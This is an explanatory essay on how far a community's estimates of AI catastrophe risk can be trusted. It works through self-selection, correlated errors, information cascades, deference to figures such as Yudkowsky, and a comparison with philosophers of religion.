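Trammell imagines a situation in which most people, if chosen at random and made to listen to every argument, would remain unpersuaded. Researchers can't compel people to listen, but they can pay them. For *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, an interviewer sent unsolicited emails to AI researchers, paid 11 to take part, interviewed each for 40 to 60 minutes, and presented reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI. Six of the 11 had recently had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

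Payment and a fixed appointment make a person less likely to leave after the first weak argument. But the audience is still not random, because researchers who thought the subject silly could ignore the email. An hour is also too short for the many rounds of objection and reply that Trammell has in mind.

A stricter test would invite people at random, record how many refused, and pay the rest only if they finished. After every round, it would ask for their estimates and whether they would have stopped there without the money. If those who wanted to stop after round one came to agree with the others by round five, this would suggest that the community normally loses people whom its later arguments could have persuaded. If they remained unconvinced after hearing everything, agreement among the people who normally stay would be due more to unconvinced people dropping out.

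## How much do estimates add when people share sources and defer?

People who stay in a community read the same essays, talk to each other and sometimes adopt each other's numbers, so forty of their doom estimates contain less information than forty from people who have never met. The more closely the community members' errors are correlated, the less information their estimates contain.

### Counting correlated estimates

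Suppose forty people estimate a tower's height by eye, and each is typically wrong by 10 metres. If their errors are unrelated, the high and low guesses largely cancel, and the average is typically off by only 10 ÷ √40, or about 1.6 metres. But if they all compare the tower with a nearby lamp post and make the same mistake about the lamp post's height, they share part of their error, and averaging will not remove that part.

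Statisticians describe the relationship between two people's errors with a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Take n equally reliable people, each with an error variance of σ² (the square of the typical error, so 100 for the tower), and suppose every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains σ² once for each person, and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing a person with someone else. Turning the sum into an average divides this variance by n², which leaves σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

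m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of estimates, meaning how many independent estimates would be as informative as the n correlated ones. Forty estimates count as about 8 (40/4.9) at ρ = 0.1 and about 2 (40/20.5) at ρ = 0.5.

| Correlation ρ | 10 estimates count as | 40 estimates count as | 400 estimates count as | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | none |
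| 0.01 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 80.2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between estimates, which would be hard to notice, makes 400 estimates only as informative as 80 independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper limits on precision and value tend to be remarkably low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) offers an intuition for their result.

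The values of ρ in the table are only illustrations. Nobody seems to have published a measured correlation for doom estimates. It would be hard to measure because a researcher would need the same people's errors on many similar questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Readers also can't work out ρ from the spread of the estimates. If ρ is 0.5 in the tower example, the forty guesses still typically differ from their average by about 7 metres. Someone who saw only the guesses and assumed they were independent would expect the average to be off by about 1.1 metres, but it is typically off by 7.2. Similarly, a community whose doom estimates range from 1% to 90% may still share a large error.

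The missing value of ρ matters a great deal. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, and one well-informed person's agreement would multiply her odds by 1.5. If forty such people agree and their errors are independent, she should become practically certain. If their errors follow a bell curve with ρ = 0.1, the forty should count as only about eight independent people and raise her estimate to 75%. At ρ = 0.5, they should count as about two and raise it to 20%.

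An outsider's estimate can add far more than estimates from additional members. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the group from forty to eighty raises the effective number from 1.95 to 1.98. Adding to the original forty one equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to 2.95. The best weighting gives the outsider about a third of the total weight, while a simple average of all 41 estimates gives the outsider about 2%. The gain is smaller if the outsider is less reliable than the members.

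Some evidence from forecasting suggests that the benefit of adding people to a group has a limit. In *Partial Information Framework* (2015), adding forecasters beyond about 30 made no difference under standard methods, which treat every forecast as the truth plus random error. But a method designed to identify information that each forecaster had and the others did not kept improving as the group grew. New members of a community can therefore contribute something even if their estimates resemble everyone else's, provided that they have different information and someone extracts it.

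A decision-maker who has no idea how her sources are related could plan for the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proves that if she has two options and the world can be in one of two states, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses a single source and ignores the rest. A long list of people who agree then guarantees her no higher payoff than the best of them would alone. Most people know something about how their sources are related and can do better than this.

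### How copying hides what people know

People's errors can become correlated just because they see each other's answers. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which seeing other people's predictions made a group's predictions more alike, and notes that this can make the group less accurate. An extreme version is the information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own information stops reaching others. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, reviews the research that followed.

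In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether a claim is true. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. Ann goes first and follows her clue, so everyone can tell what it was. If Bob's clue agrees with Ann's, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and we suppose he follows his own.

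Carol decides next. If Ann and Bob both said yes, she should say yes even when her own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Dan therefore learns nothing about Carol's clue from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says yes, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagreed, their clues cancel out and Carol relies on her own, as Ann did.

Ann and Bob are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and in the remaining 42% the process starts again. So 9/58 of cascades, or about 15.5%, settle on the wrong answer. Copying is sensible for each individual, because someone who relies on a single clue is wrong 30% of the time. But if 25 people decided separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Because everyone who joins a cascade ignores their own clue, an observer who sees a thousand people agree has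 no better evidence than two clues, and should be about 84.5% confident.

The error rate depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. If Bob tosses a coin whenever his clue conflicts with Ann's choice, his agreement with her becomes less informative, and 24.7% of cascades are wrong.

A respected first speaker can make a group more likely to be wrong. Suppose everybody knows that Ann's clue is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Bob should then copy her even when his clue disagrees, and so should everyone else. The group relies on Ann alone and is wrong 29% of the time, almost twice as often as when the first two people each followed their own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a precaution against this from the Talmud. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges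 spoke before they knew what their elders thought.

The model fits a decision to join the AI safety field better than it fits a doom estimate. Joining or staying away gives others little idea of how close the decision was, whereas someone who hears an estimate of 10% and answers 12% reveals that her own evidence points slightly upwards. Cascades usually do not occur when people can choose any number and adjust it to fit what they know. They can still occur if people choose from a short list of round figures, because a weak clue may not move someone from one figure to the next. In one set of calculations with clues that were right 70% of the time, going from three possible answers to five cut the eventual error from 0.5 to under 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When clues were right only 51% of the time, people kept copying an answer at or near the middle even with 49 to choose from.

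Simple cascades are also fragile. Since the agreement is based on about two clues, one more public clue can be enough to make people use their own information again. The model therefore explains a sudden fashion better than a belief that has survived years of public criticism. Shared sources can sustain a mistaken belief for much longer, because each new piece of evidence reaches people through the same few interpreters.

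### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

If a few respected people set the range of estimates for everyone else, their accuracy becomes important. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warned readers against giving too much weight to one of them, Yudkowsky, who had recently begun to say in public that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought this was making a fair number of people more frightened than they needed to be, because they deferred either to Yudkowsky or to others who did. He was most concerned about newcomers, who may not know how widely views differ.

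Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. Five are predictions or arguments, and a commenter who puts the chance of doom above 50% answered them one by one.

| When | What Yudkowsky predicted or argued | Garfinkel's criticism | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology, which can build things atom by atom, would probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause extinction | It didn't happen | Yudkowsky was barely 20, and later disowned what he wrote at that age |
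| 2001 | His small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't happen | The prediction itself was labelled "only a guess" |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could build an AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over | Progress has required enormous amounts of computing power and data | Sudden, concentrated progress is still likely |
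| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | The arguments of the time had important gaps | The arguments were sound, and 50% was probably too low |
| Mid-2010s | Capable AI will pursue consistent goals, because inconsistent choices waste resources | The mathematics behind this implies little about real AI systems | This is one of the central valid reasons for concern |

The other example was that Yudkowsky did not seem to have taken these mistakes into account when he judged his own reliability. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Someone else replied that disowning an old opinion doesn't remove the failed prediction from his record. If Yudkowsky has changed how he makes forecasts, his early failures are weaker evidence about his current forecasts, but they are still relevant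 to a claim that his record is exceptionally good.

Only the failures from 1999 and 2001 are clear. The table's other three rows concern questions on which AI researchers still disagreed, so a reader who shares the commenter's views would find little wrong with them. Garfinkel also said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. A few bad forecasts can show that someone makes large mistakes, but not how often, because nobody has counted the good ones.

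After a long discussion, Garfinkel published a list of things he would change. He regretted not explaining how he found the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists. He had first meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped that claim when he realised he could not defend it. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his central thesis, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. That required weighing the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, which he had barely tried to do.

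Garfinkel did stand by the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He thought the nanotechnology example was especially relevant because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now believes about AI. He also still thought that deference to Yudkowsky changes people's minds. His main evidence was the strong reaction to the essay in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity could at best die with dignity. The essay contained few new arguments, and Garfinkel could not imagine it having such an effect under another author's name.

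The strong reaction suggests that the essay may have changed readers' estimates, but many people could have responded because they were alarmed by Yudkowsky's tone or wanted to disagree with him. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking readers for their estimates before and after they read the essay.

Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, a risk he still called extremely high. He said that averaging the views of everyone who has thought hard about AI risk is an imperfect alternative to trusting Yudkowsky, because selection effects may have filled that group with people who overestimate the risk.

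### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that many people rely too heavily on Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought Garfinkel's essay judged Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He argued that forecasting next year's events is very different from opening up a new subject, where a mixed record is "the price of entry". In his view, researchers with cleaner records have mostly avoided large claims, often because they lacked the early insights needed to make them.

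The cascade model gives this argument some support. If people in Bob's position slightly overrate their own clues, they always follow them instead of tossing a coin. Their choices then reveal more to everyone else, and the share of wrong cascades falls from 24.7% to 15.5%. But this benefit depends on the others knowing how good Bob's clue really is. If they believed it was as good as he thinks, they would copy him too readily and might lose the benefit.

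Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker does not necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. He later compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory. That person deserves credit for noticing a possibility that others dismissed, but may not be the best judge of whether it is true. Someone can also be early because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

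Ngo thought people should defer mainly to find out which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people who have to make decisions now do need the probabilities. His example was preventing engineered pandemics, which has little lasting value if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. At a 50% chance of doom, the work matters in half of possible futures. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it matters in one out of 10,000, which makes it 5,000 times less valuable than at 50%. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was closer to 95%, which would make the work only ten times less valuable than at 50%.

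These large differences arise when someone adopts Yudkowsky's number outright. Ngo had in mind something more like a compromise between several worldviews. Suppose a funder gives Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 0.3 and her own estimate of 50% a weight of 0.7. Her estimate of humanity's chance of surviving AI falls from 50% to 35%, so pandemic prevention loses less than a third of its value. If she uses 95% instead of 99.99%, the chance of survival is 36.5%, which hardly changes her decision, so the weight she gives Yudkowsky's number matters more than its exact value.

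This helps Ngo's case about grants, but doom estimates are very sensitive to the weight. If someone who would otherwise say 5% gives a weight of 0.1 to another person's estimate of 99%, she ends up at about 14%. With a weight of 0.3, she ends up at about 33%. If many people in a community do this, their estimates will rise together even if none of them has learned anything new about AI.

Ngo also argued that effective altruism's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel was not convinced. The shift is good evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement if members examined his arguments and found them correct. To the extent that they trusted him instead, treating their agreement as further evidence counts his opinion twice. The selection critics raise this same question, and neither Ngo nor Garfinkel had measured how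 much of the agreement came from trust.

Ngo warned that track records can be a misleading guide to whose views deserve weight. Yudkowsky may usually state his independent impressions, while more cautious researchers state all-things-considered beliefs. The cautious researchers will tend to look better calibrated, just as someone who always repeats the group average will seldom look foolish, despite adding nothing to what the group knows. If newcomers choose whom to trust by how well calibrated they look, they will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and may give too little weight to the people who supplied the original ideas.

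### How much do members defer?

The best available survey concerns AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Its background is a worry that Sam Clarke raised on the EA Forum in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that few people who quote a date had formed their own view, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. Members who kept hearing the same dates would then mistake repetition for confirmation. Clarke thought doom estimates could have the same problem.

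*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports whom 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy.

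The survey partly supports Clarke's suspicion. Respondents named a few people far more often than the rest. Clarke and his colleague grouped three of them, Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, because their forecasts relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who defers to all three has fewer than three independent sources. But many respondents also relied on their own judgement, and one reader of the results was surprised by how many different people they named. Yudkowsky was clearly influential but was not the main authority. He may have had more influence on doom estimates, which the survey did not cover.

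Anyone could answer the survey, and people who have worked out their own view may have been keener to do so. Some respondents may also have claimed an independent view because it sounds better than a borrowed one. The survey had no question about how much weight respondents gave each person, or how much thought someone needs to put in before a view counts as their own. It also recorded only the first step of deference. If a respondent trusts a friend who trusts Cotra, only the friend's name appears in the data.

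One commenter on Clarke's post traced such a chain. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain milestone. When the commenter asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or more forecasts may have contained little more information than one. The forecast came true about a year later, so the people who copied it were right, even though they could not explain why.

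People can defer without noticing. Another commenter described hearing that AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason. The listener may think the reason persuaded her when she really adopted the number because she trusts the speaker, and used the reason as an excuse. People who defer this way won't report it in surveys about whom they defer to.

An AI safety researcher who considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI described deferring to him in a LessWrong essay. When asked around 2016 why they worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, the researcher usually gave a long technical justification. A more honest answer, the researcher wrote, would have started with the fact that Yudkowsky was working on it. The researcher thinks this deference led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little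 into persuading people not to build dangerous AI. It also reduced criticism, because outsiders who wanted to challenge the plan had to argue with a whole community even though the reasoning came mostly from one man.

A commenter replied that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these strategic questions for themselves. The commenter thought Yudkowsky explained the background to the problem well, but that others wrongly assumed he was equally good at choosing what to do about it. The researcher answered that each question could take a career to master, so some deference is unavoidable, and asked people to be open about it. For example, they could say that they expect AGI soon mainly because two named people do, and critics could then examine those two people's reasons. Another reader worried that this would excuse people from defending their beliefs, and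 suggested that they give both the real source of a belief and the best argument they know for it. The researcher agreed. If forty people labelled their doom estimates this way, a listener could count how many sources the forty estimates relied on.

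## Does having studied the arguments closely answer the criticism?

Believers can reply that some of the people everyone else relies on have studied AI risk for years. The drop-out filter retains people who find the case plausible, but it also retains those who have examined it most closely, and we usually give such people's conclusions extra weight. For example, a patient with a heart murmur consults a cardiologist without worrying that cardiologists chose their field out of an interest in hearts.

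The reply is strongest when it rests on how people's estimates changed with study, rather than on the estimates they ended up with. Suppose 100 people join a community because they have a hunch that AI is dangerous, and each gives doom a probability of 20%. They spend a year studying the arguments, and nobody leaves. If the case is sound, perhaps 70 of them raise their estimates and 30 lower them, and if it is flawed, the numbers are reversed. Selection explains why all 100 started at 20%, but not why 70 of them went up. An outsider who sees those 70 increases therefore learns something about the arguments, while one who sees only the final estimates can't tell how much of each was there at the start.

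### Judging a case by its critics

A believer who worries about being misled can read critics of the case for AI risk. Raemon, a LessWrong user, described doing this in a comment on Noosphere89's post about drop-out. Raemon had held back from fully accepting the case because it was complicated, and a clever advocate might have made it persuasive even if it was false. Over about four years, Raemon read replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who seemed to Raemon not to understand or address the main points. Raemon has since seen critics who addressed most of those points. Some offered other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it, but none convinced Raemon that the risk is small.

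Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought selection made it weak evidence. Its strength depends on who writes criticism. Suppose 90% of published replies to a sound case miss its main points, compared with 70% of replies to a flawed case. Ten independent replies that all miss the main points then multiply the odds that the case is sound by about 12. But if the people best able to find the flaw lost interest early and never wrote anything, the figure for a flawed case might be 88%, and the same ten replies would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

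Raemon also had to decide which points were the main ones, and may have learned this partly from the advocates. Advocates can mistake a critic who rejects their framing of the question for one who has missed the point. The better critics therefore provided a fairer test, because Raemon accepted that they had engaged with the case but still found their objections insufficient. Another reader might have found the same objections decisive.

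### Why knowing more does not explain an open disagreement

Trammell used to think that effective altruists should give one another's judgement no more weight than anyone else's on disputed questions. The community's early concern about covid and its expectations of AI progress led him to look for a better rule. In a forum essay he wrote after his account of drop-out, he argued that believers cannot explain a public disagreement just by saying they know more than their opponents.

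His argument relies on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people would have the same beliefs if neither had any evidence, both reason correctly, and both know these things about each other. Suppose they also know each other's current probability for some event, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then their probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen completely different evidence and never share it.

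Two sisters, for example, both think at first that there is a 30% chance of rain. One reads the forecast and raises her estimate to 80%. The other hasn't seen the forecast, but she should now say 80% too, because she knows how it changed the estimate of someone who thinks exactly as she does. If she still says 30%, she must suspect that her sister misreads forecasts or has always been gloomy about the weather, since not having read the forecast can't fully explain their disagreement.

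Trammell applied this to Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who disagree about the risk from AI. Some believers say they can side with Yudkowsky because Zuckerberg has studied the arguments much less. But if that were the only difference, Zuckerberg could have raised his estimate just by noticing that a better-informed person was worried. Since he hasn't, he presumably doubts Yudkowsky's starting assumptions or reasoning, and he may be right to. Trammell therefore counts Yudkowsky's alarm as evidence of danger and Zuckerberg's disbelief as evidence against it. Both pieces of evidence become stronger the more expert we think Yudkowsky is, because disagreeing with a greater expert should take a better reason.

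How much an outsider's disbelief matters depends on whether he would have changed his mind if the specialists were right. Suppose a reader thinks the specialists are 50% likely to be right, and a thoughtful outsider, after hearing their views, would be persuaded 60% of the time if they are right and 30% of the time if they are wrong. If he stays unconvinced, the reader should lower her estimate to about 36%. But an outsider who would ignore the specialists 95% of the time in either case gives her no reason to change her estimate. Zuckerberg may be closer to the second kind, since he runs a company that builds AI and has an interest in believing it safe. Someone like Garfinkel, who studied the arguments for years and ended up at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, is more informative because his doubts about high estimates cannot come from not knowing them.

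Trammell makes a similar objection to believers who claim that effective altruists have better methods, such as prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and practice at judging their own confidence. Outsiders can see those methods too, and could defer to the people who use them. Many other groups also claim to have better methods, including academics, who point to peer review, and conservatives, who point to the wisdom of tradition.

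### What a changed mind tells an onlooker

Trammell's solution is to ask how a group came to hold its unusual belief. In his example, half the population are sceptics who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and the other half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. A researcher then investigates. There is a 1/10 chance that her findings will justify raising her probability by 1/6, a 1/10 chance that they will justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance that she will find nothing useful. Afterwards, she reports a probability of 1/2.

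She may have started as a sceptic and found evidence that raised her estimate from 1/3 to 1/2, or she may have started as an enthusiast and found nothing. The second history is eight times as likely. An onlooker who does not know her history therefore thinks there is a 1/9 chance that she found evidence that would justify a rise of 1/6, and raises his own estimate by 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54. An onlooker who knows her history can raise his estimate by the full 1/6 if she found the evidence, or leave it unchanged if she found nothing.

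| What the onlooker knows | If he started at 1/3 | If he started at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| She now says 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| She started at 1/3 and found evidence | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| She started at 1/2 and found nothing | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) |

An onlooker who knows that she was a converted sceptic can confidently say the probability is at least 1/2, even if he can't decide which starting point was sensible. He will disagree with every sceptic who knows only her final answer, but he doesn't have to think he is cleverer than they are, because he knows something about her that they don't.

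Trammell's researcher is equally likely to have started as a sceptic or an enthusiast, but selection can change that mix. If nine in ten researchers start as enthusiasts, her answer of 1/2 is 72 times as likely to come from an enthusiast who found nothing as from a converted sceptic. An uninformed onlooker should then raise his estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points in the original example. If instead half are sceptics and research is more revealing, with a 4/10 chance of justifying a move in each direction, he should raise it by 11 points. Close study can therefore make a group's opinion strong evidence, provided that its members did not nearly all start as enthusiasts and that study often changes minds.

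Trammell's rule is to move towards a group's unusual belief if learning explains more of it than a quick look would suggest, and away from it if learning explains less. He gives effective altruists' estimates of existential risk from AI slightly more weight than other people's. He accepts that many members were worried before anyone had done much research, and that later arrivals tended to stay if they found the worry plausible and leave if they found it crazy. He gives members significantly more weight on whether AI will make the economy grow explosively, because he thinks many of them, including himself, started with ordinary expectations and changed their minds through research. He gives them less weight on polyamory, because he sees no sign that they have thought about it more carefully than anyone else. He expects readers to disagree with some of these judgements.

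One commenter objected that a group's starting assumptions can deserve credit. If effective altruists are temperamentally open to ideas that sound like science fiction, and such ideas keep coming true, their hunches have a good track record. Trammell replied that outsiders can see the same track record. A believer who gives it more weight than outsiders do must explain what the outsiders are missing.

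### Who has changed their mind?

Karnofsky is one of the best-documented converts. He described his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard about AI risk in 2007, he understood the basic logic, but hardly any relevant experts endorsed it, so he assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish.

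By 2012 Karnofsky had guessed that the main counterargument was that AI might remain a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to someone, as a navigation app shows a driver a route. Much of the worry concerned agents, which would act on the answer themselves. Supporters of Yudkowsky's institute could not give Karnofsky a good explanation of why advanced AI was likely to be an agent.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risk, but also seemed to have no concrete reasons to dismiss it. The following year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning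 AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and didn't see any AI researcher make the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Karnofsky was a sceptic who abandoned his position when his prediction failed, so he does well on Trammell's test. But much of what he learned only removed a reason for doubt. If experts have no good rebuttal because they have never thought about the question, their silence isn't evidence for or against the risk. He gained more direct evidence from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward. That evidence suggested that effective agents might be easier to build than effective tools.

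Karnofsky also changed his mind partly out of deference. Open Philanthropy's account includes his growing respect for the effective altruism community, which made him more inclined to believe that its members had thought their arguments through. Anyone who counts his opinion separately from theirs is therefore partly counting theirs twice. By 2016 he believed that AI risk was real and worth a funder's money, which is compatible with a low doom estimate. He has since joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he gave roughly a 50% chance that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. His account from 2016 can't show how he reached that figure.

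Other conversions concern only one step in the argument. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik recalls that general AI once seemed a crazy idea to him but looked more probable when he examined it, which he says is rare for a bold claim. He put the chance of at least human-level AI within about 300 years at around 75%, assuming no major disaster. His change of mind is evidence that such AI is possible, but someone could share his estimate and still expect the AI to be harmless.

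Published accounts of people changing their minds are a filtered sample too. Someone who becomes worried about AI may take a job in the field and write an essay about why, while someone who stops worrying may move on to another subject. Suppose ten people become more worried and ten become less worried. If nine of the first group and two of the second write about it, nine of the eleven published accounts will describe growing worry.

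In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that over about three years the community had become less gloomy about AI and less likely to believe in sudden leaps and very short timelines. He warned that he might be exaggerating the shift and that his experience might be unrepresentative. He also doubted that new evidence could fully explain it. If members' estimates can fall without much new evidence, presumably they can also rise that way.

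Social pressure is one way this could happen. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has described what felt like pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI. His biggest worry about his beliefs is that they would be very different if he had been among different people. So a member who arrived as a sceptic and became a believer may have been persuaded by the arguments, or may have gradually come to agree with their friends.

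Surveys cover more people than published stories do, but their questions are less precise. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, Rethink Priorities found that 42% had changed which cause they focused on since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. About 23% of respondents had therefore moved towards the group of causes that includes AI, so many members did not arrive with their current priorities. But these causes also include pandemics and nuclear war, and someone could move towards them after deciding that future generations matter more, without changing their estimate of any risk. The survey also could not reach people who had changed their minds and left.

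In another edition of the survey, 47% of highly engaged members gave top priority only to causes aimed at the long-term future, and 13% only to near-term causes. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%. Members may become more concerned about the long-term future as they learn more, or those who already care about it may get more involved. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people when they joined and again years later, including those who had left.

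### What happens to philosophers of religion?

Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison because a researcher has asked them how their beliefs changed. In one survey, 72.3% of them believed in God, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. If close study of the arguments always deserved deference, atheists would have to take that gap very seriously.

*Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012) reports a debate among philosophers about whether the theist majority in philosophy of religion should make dissenters less confident and persuade non-specialists to defer. The main reply was that believers choose to enter the field and judge its arguments with a bias towards what they already think. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a post by a philosophy blogger, takes the other side, arguing that philosophers of religion are the relevant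 experts, if anyone is, and that selection has also shaped the largely atheist profession around them. An effective altruist who rejects this defence of theism but uses the same defence for AI risk has to find a relevant difference between the two fields.

The best evidence on how study affects religious belief comes from De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018). She surveyed 139 academic philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. Of these, 61.1% were theists, and 43.9% said their religious upbringing or identity had drawn them to the field. Eleven of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been religious believers.

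We can work out from these answers where people began, if we assume that everyone who reported no such switch began on their current side.

| | Now theists | Now atheists or agnostics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as believers | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as atheists or agnostics | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Theists made up 73% of this group at the start and 72% at the end. Nearly one in five people switched sides, but almost equal numbers switched each way. Theists therefore seem to be a large majority in the field mainly because of who entered it, and their majority gives an outsider little reason to think that the arguments favour theism.

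The table also shows how a count of converts can mislead. Only 14% of those who began as believers gave up their belief, while 34% of those who began without it became theists. Yet former believers make up 36% of the atheists and agnostics, and former atheists and agnostics only 13% of the theists. These shares make study seem to favour atheism because far more people in the field began as believers. Someone who counts conversions to AI risk likewise needs to know how many people started on each side.

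These figures leave out anyone who lost their faith and then left the field, and they depend on people's memories of their past beliefs. They also do not show that study has no effect on judgement. In an earlier survey, De Cruz asked philosophers to rate the strength of arguments about God. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes her finding that religious belief was the main predictor of the ratings, but specialising in philosophy of religion still made a difference after she accounted for belief.

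De Cruz does not think self-selection alone should make a philosopher less confident. A Christian who realises that his upbringing led him into the field has not learned that Christians are bad at philosophy. De Cruz is more troubled by the narrow range of options her colleagues consider. She compares them to someone who carefully picks the best of three answers to a puzzle, then finds that the book was missing pages and there were really 30. That person should become less confident, even though their reasoning about the three was fair. A careful student of AI risk faces the same problem if the community's reading covers only a few of the ways advanced AI might turn out.

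She also found that only 18% of respondents reported little or no change in their religious views, and concluded that prejudice is a smaller problem than critics suppose. But another 16.5% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a person who only looks for support for an existing belief would probably say the same.

Nobody seems to have published a similar table for people who work on AI safety. Researchers recorded estimates before and after one structured debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, but they followed the participants only for the length of the project, not from their first contact with the subject.

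### Every field selects its members

Believers can fairly point out that every specialist field is self-selected. People who are not interested in rocks do not become geologists, but we still trust geologists about rocks. If self-selection were enough to discredit a field, we could trust hardly any experts.

People in many fields, however, can discover their mistakes in ways that do not depend on who joined the field. A cardiologist can see whether patients recover, and a meteorologist who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Results like these can expose an error that everyone in the profession shares. Philosophers of religion get very little feedback of this kind.

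Doom estimates also get little feedback. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Years of survival are weak evidence too. Someone who expects an 80% chance of doom over the next century, spread evenly, gives humanity an 85% chance of surviving the first decade. Someone who expects a 10% chance over the century gives it a 99% chance. Surviving the decade therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second estimate over the first by only about 1.2. It would be even weaker evidence against someone who expected the danger to come later, when AI is more capable.

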